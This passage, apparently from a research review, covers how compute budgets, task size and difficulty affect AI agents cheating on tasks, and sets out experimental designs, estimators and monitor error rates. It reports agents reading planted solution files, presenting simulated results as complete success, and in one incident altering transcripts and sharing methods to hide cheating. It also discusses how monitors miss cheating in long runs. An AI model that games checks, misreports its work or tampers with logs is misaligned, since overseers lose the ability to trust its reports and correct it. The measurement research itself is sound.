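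Monitors may also miss more cheating on larger tasks. When Zhong and colleagues gave language-model monitors transcripts of known cheating, the monitors caught 86–89% of cases on competition problems but only 42–65% on larger software tasks. If agents cheated in 10% of runs on both, monitors like these would detect cheating in about 9% of runs on the competition problems and 4–7% on the software tasks. If cheating does increase with task size or difficulty, the increase could therefore be larger than it appears.

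Greenblatt's observations come from one user's experience, mostly with Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6. He often gives agents very difficult projects and lets them run for a long time without supervision. The agents cheated much more often when a task was very hard and no program could grade it cleanly. On some kinds of task with these properties, they cheated well over half the time.

He also found cheating more likely when it closely resembled legitimate work. For example, an agent building a software exploit may need to simulate part of the attack while it works on another. Some agents then presented mostly simulated results as a complete success. An agent could do this on an easy task too, if nobody checked whether the final result was real.

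Greenblatt saw much more cheating from Opus 4.6 than from Opus 4.5, but he had started giving agents tasks that invite cheating at about the time Opus 4.6 came out. He thinks the change in tasks may explain much of the difference. Any comparison of budgets in his kind of work has the same problem, because operators usually give long autonomous runs to the hardest projects.

### Cheating when honest success is common

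Agents also cheat on tasks they could often complete honestly. In Roth and colleagues' leaderboard, each model played a run of three games in each of 21 environments. In the environments with a hidden solution file, Grok 4.1 Fast opened the file in 56% of runs, although it won 66% of its honest games. o3 opened the file in 29% of runs and won 74% of its honest games. GPT-5.4 Mini never opened the file, although it won only 34% of its honest games.

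The win rates may overstate how easy the games were, because they exclude games in which a model cheated. If a model cheats mainly when it is losing, the remaining games will look easier than average. The cybersecurity tests in *Every Model Cheats* do not have this problem. Agents there passed honestly more often when the prompt forbade cheating, so some had apparently been cheating on challenges they could solve.

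If difficulty were the main cause, more capable models should also cheat less on a fixed set of tasks, because they find those tasks easier. The evidence is mixed. Rogero notes that *SpecBench* found smaller gaps for more capable models, while Cursor's audit found that more capable models generally cheated more, except among GPT models. *ImpossibleBench* also found more cheating by more capable models, except among Claude models, but that result doesn't count against difficulty as a cause, because greater capability can't make an impossible task easier to complete honestly.

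## Experiments and estimators that separate compute from difficulty

To find out whether compute itself changes how often an agent cheats, an experimenter has to vary the compute while keeping the task the same. Making k attempts at one task multiplies the compute by k and leaves the task's difficulty, size and shortcuts unchanged. But if the attempts are independent and each has probability q of containing cheating, the probability that at least one does is 1 − (1 − q)^k, which depends only on q and k. Independent attempts therefore can't show whether compute changes the agent's behaviour, but they give a baseline for other ways of using the same compute.

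Let q_i be the probability that an agent cheats on task i in one attempt with compute budget B. Over k independent attempts, it would cheat at least once with probability 1 − (1 − q_i)^k. If the agent cheats more often than this when it gets the same total compute, kB, in another form, such as one long run, the extra compute has done more than add opportunities to cheat.

The experimenter has to calculate this baseline for each task and then average the results. In the earlier example of two tasks with rates of 2% and zero, the correct baseline for k = 100 is 43%, not 63%. If 55% of long runs contained cheating, a comparison with 63% would wrongly suggest that long runs had made the agent cheat less.

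### The same compute spent in three ways

A direct test gives the same tasks and the same total budget, kB, to three arrangements of agents.

| Arrangement | Budget | Can build on its own earlier work | Can use other agents' work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate runs | k runs with B each | Only within each run | No |
| Long run | One run with kB | Throughout | No |
| Connected agents | k agents with B each | Only within each run | Yes |

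Comparing the long run with the separate runs measures the effect of letting the agent continue, with its memory of failures and any loophole it has noticed, instead of starting again. Comparing the connected agents with the separate runs measures the effect of contact between agents. Comparing the long run with the connected agents cannot identify a cause, because they differ in too many ways, but it would help an operator choose between them.

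For connected agents, the experimenter should record both the chance that at least one agent cheats and the share of agents that cheat. In the two-step model of a spreading cheat, contact between agents greatly raised the share that cheated without changing the chance that at least one did. Tokens used in messages between agents should count towards the budget.

Stopping rules can distort comparisons between several short runs and one long run. If an agent has a 1% chance of finishing honestly and a 0.1% chance of cheating on every action, ten separate runs of up to 100 actions have a 47% chance of including at least one case of cheating, compared with 9% for one run of up to 1,000 actions. The risk per action is the same, but the long run stops once the task is finished, while the other short runs continue after one finishes.

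The remedy is to start each separate run only if the previous one used up its budget without finishing or cheating. If u is the chance of that happening in a single run, the baseline becomes

q × (1 − u^k)/(1 − u)

which is 9% in the example, the same as for the long run. If the agent can't finish honestly and never gives up, u is 1 − q and the formula reduces to 1 − (1 − q)^k. An experimenter who lets all k separate runs finish can calculate both baselines from the same data. The contact comparison should use the ordinary one, because connected agents work at the same time.

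An agent may also give up early in a long run and leave most of its budget unused. Urging it to continue would add pressure that the separate runs lack. It is better to let the agent stop, compare the arrangements by their allowed budgets, and report how much each one used.

### Bundling small tasks

To test the effect of task size, an experimenter can join several unrelated small tasks into one large task. If size only adds occasions to cheat, the chance that the bundle contains cheating is

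1 − (1 − q₁)(1 − q₂)…(1 − qₙ)

where each q is the rate when the agent does that task alone. For eight tasks with a rate of 1% and two with a rate of 10%, this gives 25%. A measured rate of 40%, from enough runs to rule out chance, would mean that the agent behaves differently when the tasks come together.

For the prediction to hold, the tasks must share no files or answers, each must keep its own shortcuts, and the bundle's budget must be the sum of the separate budgets. The experimenter should also shuffle the task order, and can then compare the rate on each task with the rate for the same task alone to see whether any excess builds up towards the end of the bundle.

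The grading rule can also make a bundle of tasks more difficult. If the agent completes each of ten tasks honestly 90% of the time and the bundle passes only when all ten are right, its honest success rate is 35%, so bundling has increased the difficulty as well as the amount of work. Giving credit for each task separately avoids this. Running both versions would show how much of any excess cheating comes from the all-or-nothing rule.

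The bundle can also contain more cheating in total than predicted while being less likely to contain any. In the example, the expected number of tasks with cheating is the sum of the rates, 0.28. When Roth and colleagues had models play ten games of Wordle in one conversation, a model that had cheated once almost always cheated again. An agent like that could easily average more than 0.28 tasks with cheating per bundle, with all the cheating in a few bundles. The experimenter therefore needs to compare both the average number of tasks with cheating and the probability of any cheating with their predicted values.

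Thaman's chains of small steps were close to a bundle test, but each step depended on the results of earlier ones. Roth and colleagues used ten independent games of Wordle but did not report a matching set of ten separate conversations.

### Assigning budgets at random

An experimenter can also vary the budget within each task by randomly assigning each run a budget of, say, B or 4B, so that every task gets runs at both. For each task, the effect of the larger budget is the cheating rate at 4B minus the rate at B. Differences in task difficulty can't explain the average of these effects, because every task is run at both budgets. In the invented example where 18.2% of long runs and 3.8% of short ones contained cheating, this experiment would correctly show no effect.

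The analysis must compare runs by the budgets the experimenter assigned. Sorting them by tokens used would again confound compute with difficulty, even within a single task, because a struggling agent may both use more tokens and cheat more.

Whether the agent knows its budget also matters. An agent that knows its budget is small may cheat because of time pressure. If it doesn't know its budget, it should behave the same up to B under both budgets, which the experimenter can check. The experimenter could even run everything at 4B and take the result for B from the first quarter of each run.

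*Monitoring Emergent Reward Hacking During Generation via Internal Activations* (2026) describes a small experiment that held the task fixed and compared direct answers with step-by-step reasoning, using the same models and prompts. In models fine-tuned to be partly misaligned, reasoning strengthened an internal signal associated with reward hacking in the Llama and Falcon families. In Qwen models the change was weaker or in the opposite direction. This is evidence about the models' internal activations, and the answers themselves may not have contained more cheating.

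### Holding honest success constant

A larger budget usually raises the honest success rate p as well, so the agent may cheat less because it finishes the task before it would have started cheating. Randomly assigning budgets measures the overall effect of compute, including this one, which is what an operator choosing a budget wants to know. To find out whether compute affects cheating in other ways, the experimenter has to hold p constant.

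One approach is to match tasks on p. To study size, the experimenter pairs a large task with a small one that has the same p at the same budget. To study compute, the experimenter could pair a harder task at a budget of 4B with an easier one at B, chosen so that p is equal. It is best to measure p on versions of the tasks without the shortcut, because a run in which the agent cheats doesn't show whether it could have done the work.

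Matching tasks by pass rate, p, takes many runs. An agent that passes 5 of 10 attempts could have a true p from about 24% to 76%, so two tasks with the same observed pass rate may have very different true rates. New runs on the chosen pairs would show whether their pass rates are really similar. Matched tasks can also differ in how easy they are to cheat on, which p does not measure.

The same problem affects comparisons over time. Gabor and colleagues found that Anthropic's reasoning models cheated less as they became more capable, but could not rule out that the cheating had moved to harder tasks outside their benchmark. Replacing tasks as models improve, so that p stays about the same, would help to settle this.

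The other approach is to use impossible tasks like those in *ImpossibleBench*, where p is zero at every budget. Any effect of compute must come from something other than a change in p, such as more time to find a loophole or a longer record of failure. More compute also gives the agent more time to realise that the task is impossible and report it, so cheating could rise or fall with compute.

An experiment of this kind needs tasks on which the agent cheats sometimes but not always. *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench* (Roth, Bercovich and Efroni, 2026) tested four recent models on two existing benchmarks. All four cheated on 78–100% of *ImpossibleBench* tasks, which leaves little room for compute to increase cheating. They cheated on at most 2% of *EVILGENIE* tasks, so even a large relative increase would be hard to detect.

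Their own benchmark falls between these extremes. It adds a folder containing the reference solution and the tests to each of 89 command-line tasks, and a program records every time the agent opens one of those files. GPT-5.6 Sol opened at least one in 34.5% of runs without any warning, 15.9% after a general warning about vulnerabilities, 5.7% when the prompt mentioned a possible information leak, and 0% when the prompt told it not to access solutions or tests. An experimenter could therefore choose a prompt that produces an intermediate rate before varying the budget.

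The result might apply only to that kind of shortcut. Of the four models, GLM-5.2 cheated most on the planted files and least on *ImpossibleBench*.

### A regression with an intercept for each task

With several budgets and many tasks, a regression can combine all the runs. A convenient form follows from the baseline for repeated attempts. Multiplying the compute by k changes the chance of a clean result from 1 − q to (1 − q)^k, which multiplies −log(1 − q) by k. So if q_i(b) is the cheating rate on task i with budget b, a natural model is

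log(−log(1 − q_i(b))) = α_i + β × log(b/B)

The intercept α_i covers everything about the task that stays the same across budgets, including its difficulty at budget B, its size and how obvious its shortcuts are. The slope β describes the effect of compute. If β is 1, more compute has the same effect as more independent attempts. If the rate is 10% at B, the rate at 4B would be:

| β | Cheating rate at 4B | Interpretation |
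|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10% | The budget makes no difference |
| 0.5 | 19% | Extra compute adds less than independent attempts would |
| 1 | 34% | The same as four independent attempts |
| 1.5 | 57% | Extra compute adds more than independent attempts would |

To test whether compute matters more on harder tasks, the experimenter can replace β with β + γ × D_i, where D_i is the difficulty of task i, measured as 1 − p in separate runs at budget B. A positive γ means extra compute has a stronger effect on harder tasks.

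The model assumes that the experimenter assigned budgets at random, that runs of the same task don't influence one another, and that β is the same for every task apart from any difference due to D_i. Tasks where the agent cheats in every run or in none provide no information about β. Estimating a separate α_i for each task can bias the estimate of β when there are only a few runs per task. The usual solution is to treat the α_i as draws from a common distribution, which is reasonable here because random assignment keeps the budget unrelated to the task.

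A simpler method is to calculate the difference in cheating rates for each task and average the differences. With T tasks, the standard error is s/√T, where s is the standard deviation of the differences. This standard error is clustered by task, so it treats tasks rather than runs as independent.

Clustering matters because attempts to cheat on the same task tend to succeed or fail together. CAISI found this on CVE-Bench, where an agent has to attack a server through a known software vulnerability. GPT-4o passed one task by flooding the server with random data until it stopped responding, without using the vulnerability. Several of the 15 tasks had loopholes like this, and different models found the same ones. Testing more models on those tasks would therefore add little information about how common loopholes are.

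Clustering by task multiplies the variance of an average cheating rate by about 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the number of runs per task and ρ is the correlation between runs on the same task. With 89 tasks, ten runs each and a ρ of 0.3, the factor is 3.7, so 890 runs estimate the rate about as precisely as 240 independent runs would.

### How each run ends

Whether a constant risk of cheating per action gives a β of 1 also depends on the stopping rule. In the earlier example, where the agent has a 1% chance of finishing honestly at each action, the cheating rate rises only from 6% with a limit of 100 actions to 9% with a limit of 1,000. That gives a β of about 0.2, even though the risk per action is constant. Raising the limit has little effect because most runs finish before they reach the extra actions.

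A competing-risks model deals with this by tracking each run until its first ending. A run can end in honest success, in its first act of cheating, or in giving up, which here includes submitting a wrong answer. Among runs that are still going at action t, let h_H(t), h_C(t) and h_G(t) be the chances that each of these happens on that action. The chance that a run is still going after action t is

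S(t) = the product, for every action u up to t, of 1 − h_H(u) − h_C(u) − h_G(u)

and the chance that it has cheated by action n is

F_C(n) = the sum, for every action t up to n, of S(t − 1) × h_C(t)

To estimate the chance of each of the three endings at action t, the experimenter divides the number of runs that end that way on action t by the number still going just before it. The experimenter drops a run from the calculation when it reaches its budget and does not count it as any of the three endings.

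In the next example, the agent has a 0.1% chance of cheating and a 0.2% chance of giving up at each action on any task. Its chance of finishing honestly is 1% per action on the easy task and 0.05% on the hard one.

| Task | Cheating within 100 actions | Cheating within 1,000 actions |
|---|---|---|
| Easy | 5.6% | 7.7% |
| Hard | 8.4% | 27.7% |

The larger budget raises the cheating rate by 2 percentage points on the easy task and 19 on the hard one. The agent's risk of cheating per action is constant, and the hard runs contain more cheating because they last longer. An experimenter who looked only at the totals might wrongly conclude that difficulty makes the agent respond to compute by cheating. Treating honest success and giving up as if they had cut the run short would cause another error, an estimated cheating rate of 63% at 1,000 actions for both tasks.

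The experimenter can then test whether h_C itself changes, for example with

log h_C,i(t) = α_i + β × log t + γ × (failures so far)

If the risk is constant, β and γ are zero. Without the task intercepts α_i, the estimated risk could fall over time even if each task's risk stayed constant, because the tasks that invite cheating leave the data first. Even with the intercepts, γ measures only an association unless the experimenter assigns the failures, since runs that are going badly may differ in other ways.

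The method requires a record of when the agent first cheated. It also assumes that reaching the budget is unrelated to what the agent was about to do. An agent that cheats because it sees its budget running out would violate this assumption. The method cannot predict how the agent would behave if honest success were impossible, so the experimenter has to test that by running an impossible version of the task.

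In 160 runs from *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench*, half of the first cheats came in the first quarter of the run. If the risk were constant throughout a run, that share would be about 25% for an agent that rarely cheats and about 34% for one that cheats in 60% of runs. The risk in these tasks is therefore probably highest near the start. One likely reason is that an agent that lists its files at the beginning sees the planted folder straight away. Where shortcuts are harder to find, the risk could peak later.

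### Experiments that vary both compute and difficulty

No published experiment appears to have assigned both compute and difficulty to agents and measured cheating. Several have come close.

The logic-puzzle study by Helff and colleagues varied both reasoning effort and puzzle difficulty, but its models gave single written answers. For GPT-5 Mini, more reasoning effort added almost no shortcuts on the easier puzzles and many on the harder ones. This pattern doesn't show whether extra reasoning made the model more willing to take shortcuts or better at constructing them, because either change would produce it in a model that takes shortcuts only on hard puzzles.

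Roth and colleagues' study of text games varied difficulty but did not vary compute separately. In Wordle, allowing fewer guesses made the game harder but also gave models less opportunity to use compute. Testing different reasoning budgets at each difficulty level would separate the two effects, although it would need more than the original ten runs for each combination.

*Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench* also reports more cheating on harder tasks, but it classifies difficulty by how long models took to solve each task. Agents use more compute on tasks that take longer, so the result can't distinguish the effect of difficulty from that of compute. It would be better to group the tasks by p, measured at a fixed budget and without the planted folder.

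### The Hot Mess of AI

Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, faced the same problem when they studied how reasoning length affects a model's errors. They wanted to know whether models fail in a consistent way, as a system pursuing the wrong goal might, or unpredictably. They gave each model the same question at least 30 times and divided its average error into two parts:

error = bias² + variance

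Bias is the error in the model's average answer, and variance measures how much its individual answers differ from that average. The study defines "error-incoherence" as the total variance over all questions divided by the total error.

Suppose the right answer to a multiple-choice question is A. A model that always chooses B has an incoherence of 0%, because it always makes the same mistake. A model that chooses A half the time and B the other half has an incoherence of 50% on the Brier score, one of the study's error measures.

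The study tested Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and Qwen3 models on science questions, general knowledge, software bugs and questions about AI safety, but did not test every model on every set. When the researchers sorted questions by average reasoning length, incoherence was higher and accuracy lower on the questions with longer reasoning. They acknowledge that sorting by length therefore also sorted the questions by difficulty.

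To control for difficulty, they split each question's responses at their median length and compared the longer half with the shorter half. For software bugs, they split by number of actions instead of length. Incoherence was substantially higher in the longer half, although accuracy was similar.

This rules out differences between questions, but the model still chose how long to reason. Another explanation for the same data is that, on many questions, a long argument may be able to make more of the wrong options seem plausible than a short one can. The pattern would then be a property of the questions and would reveal little about the models. This is a serious possibility because incoherence, as defined, can rise while accuracy stays the same. On the Brier score, a model that is right half the time has an incoherence of 50% if its mistakes are all B, but 67% if they are spread evenly over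 B, C and D.

The science questions may have a further problem, because the 30 responses to each one came from prompts with ten different sets of worked examples, with three responses per set. If some sets led to both longer reasoning and different answers, the comparison of halves would partly be a comparison of prompts.

The study also set reasoning budgets directly and found a small effect in the opposite direction. Larger budgets improved accuracy and slightly reduced incoherence for every model except Sonnet 4. Hägele and colleagues think larger budgets probably help models backtrack and correct errors. For an operator choosing a budget, this result is more relevant than the comparison of halves. It also means the link between longer reasoning and incoherence shouldn't be read as an effect of giving a model more compute.

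Published criticism has focused more on the definition of incoherence. *Anthropic's "Hot Mess" paper overstates its case* argues that a model with tiny errors could still have an incoherence close to 100%, and that such a score is little evidence of whether the model would pursue harmful goals. It accepts that the study could fairly have reported more incoherence on longer tasks. Sohl-Dickstein, a co-author of the study, replied that the team had revised its blog post to clarify that the measure describes the make-up of errors, not their number. He called the relationship between incoherence and task length "extremely robust". His reply does not discuss the comparison of halves.

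Consistent mistakes count as bias, so making more mistakes on harder tasks doesn't necessarily raise incoherence. If a question has only one tempting wrong answer, incoherence on the Brier score equals the model's accuracy, so it falls as the question gets harder. This answers a commenter on the critique, who argued that the result was trivial because harder tasks produce more mistakes, which count as variance.

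Incoherence does not measure cheating. In their summary, Hägele and colleagues classify reward hacking as bias, because a model that does it consistently pursues a badly chosen goal. On the software tasks, they measured error by the tests that a program failed, so a cheat that passed every test would count as no error. Their work is still useful for research on cheating because it shows that grouping runs by their natural length and assigning a budget can give opposite answers.

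### Errors in detecting cheating

Even a good monitor produces many false alarms over repeated attempts. If it wrongly flags 1% of clean transcripts, it will flag at least one of 100 attempts on 63% of tasks when the agent never cheats. A true cheating rate of 1% would produce the same result.

If the monitor catches a share s of real cheating and wrongly flags a share f of clean transcripts, it flags q × s + (1 − q) × f of all transcripts. The cheating rate is therefore

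q = (flagged share − f)/(s − f)

This correction has to come before the any-attempt formula. Suppose a monitor with s = 80% and f = 1% flags 2% of transcripts. The corrected rate is 1.3%, which gives an any-attempt rate of 72% for k = 100, whereas the uncorrected 2% would give 87%.

Having people check every flagged transcript removes most false alarms but doesn't find the cases the monitor missed. CAISI checked its successful cases this way. AISI adjusted its monitor to reduce false alarms, then tested it on cheating that people had found by hand to estimate how many cases it missed. If people and the monitor overlook the same subtle cases, the true number missed will be higher than this estimate.

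Monitor errors that vary with run length especially distort comparisons between budgets. A false-alarm rate of 0.01% per action flags 1% of honest runs at 100 actions and 9.5% at 1,000, the same pattern that a constant risk of cheating per action would produce. Missed cases can hide a real increase, because long transcripts are harder to judge. If a monitor catches 80% of cheating in short runs and 50% in long ones, a true increase from 10% to 20% would appear as an increase from 8% to 10%.

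Experimenters should therefore estimate s and f separately for each budget and each arrangement of agents. They can insert known cheating into clean transcripts of each length and measure how much of it the monitor detects. Reviewers should also not know which budget a transcript came from.

Planted files avoid some of these problems because the file system records each access, however long the run is. They miss any cheating that doesn't involve accessing those files. An agent may also access a planted file by accident, and it has more chances to do so in a longer run. In one run, Gemini 3.1 Pro described reading a test file by accident, though it then used what it had learned.

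Agents may also alter the evidence. Wijk and colleagues found small-scale alterations in roughly 7% of the transcripts they evaluated from the Hugging Face incident. Even if such changes hid all the cheating in 7% of cheating runs, a true rate of 10% would appear as 9.3%. A larger danger is that the changes might be concentrated in one arrangement. The agents in that incident shared methods for altering transcripts, which separate agents could not do. Experiments should keep their logs where agents can't reach them.

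### How many runs are needed

Measuring rare cheating takes many runs. The table gives the number of runs needed for a 95% chance of seeing at least one case. It also gives the number needed at each of two budgets for an 80% chance of detecting a doubling of the rate between them at the 5% significance level.

| Cheating rate at the smaller budget | Runs to see at least one case | Runs at each budget to detect a doubling |
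|---|---|---|
| 10% | 29 | about 200 |
| 1% | 299 | about 2,300 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 | about 23,500 |

These numbers apply to independent runs with perfect detection. If the effect of the budget varies between tasks, more runs per task won't make up for having too few tasks. Planting a shortcut in every task helps, because otherwise most tasks may produce no cheating.

Testing a long run against the baseline for separate runs takes about as much compute as detecting a doubling. With q = 1% and k = 10, the baseline is 9.6% if no run finishes early. Detecting a true rate twice that would take about 210 long runs and 210 sets of ten separate runs, which together use as much compute as 4,200 ordinary runs.

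*Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench* cost about $2,500 for 2,225 runs, or $1.12 each. At that price, the 4,200 runs would cost about $4,700 for one model, and detecting a doubling from 0.1% would cost about $53,000. The paper ran each task once under each prompt, so GPT-5.6 Sol's rate of 15.9% has a 95% interval of about 10% to 25%. That is precise enough to show the effect of a strong prompt, but detecting a moderate effect of compute would take several times as many runs.
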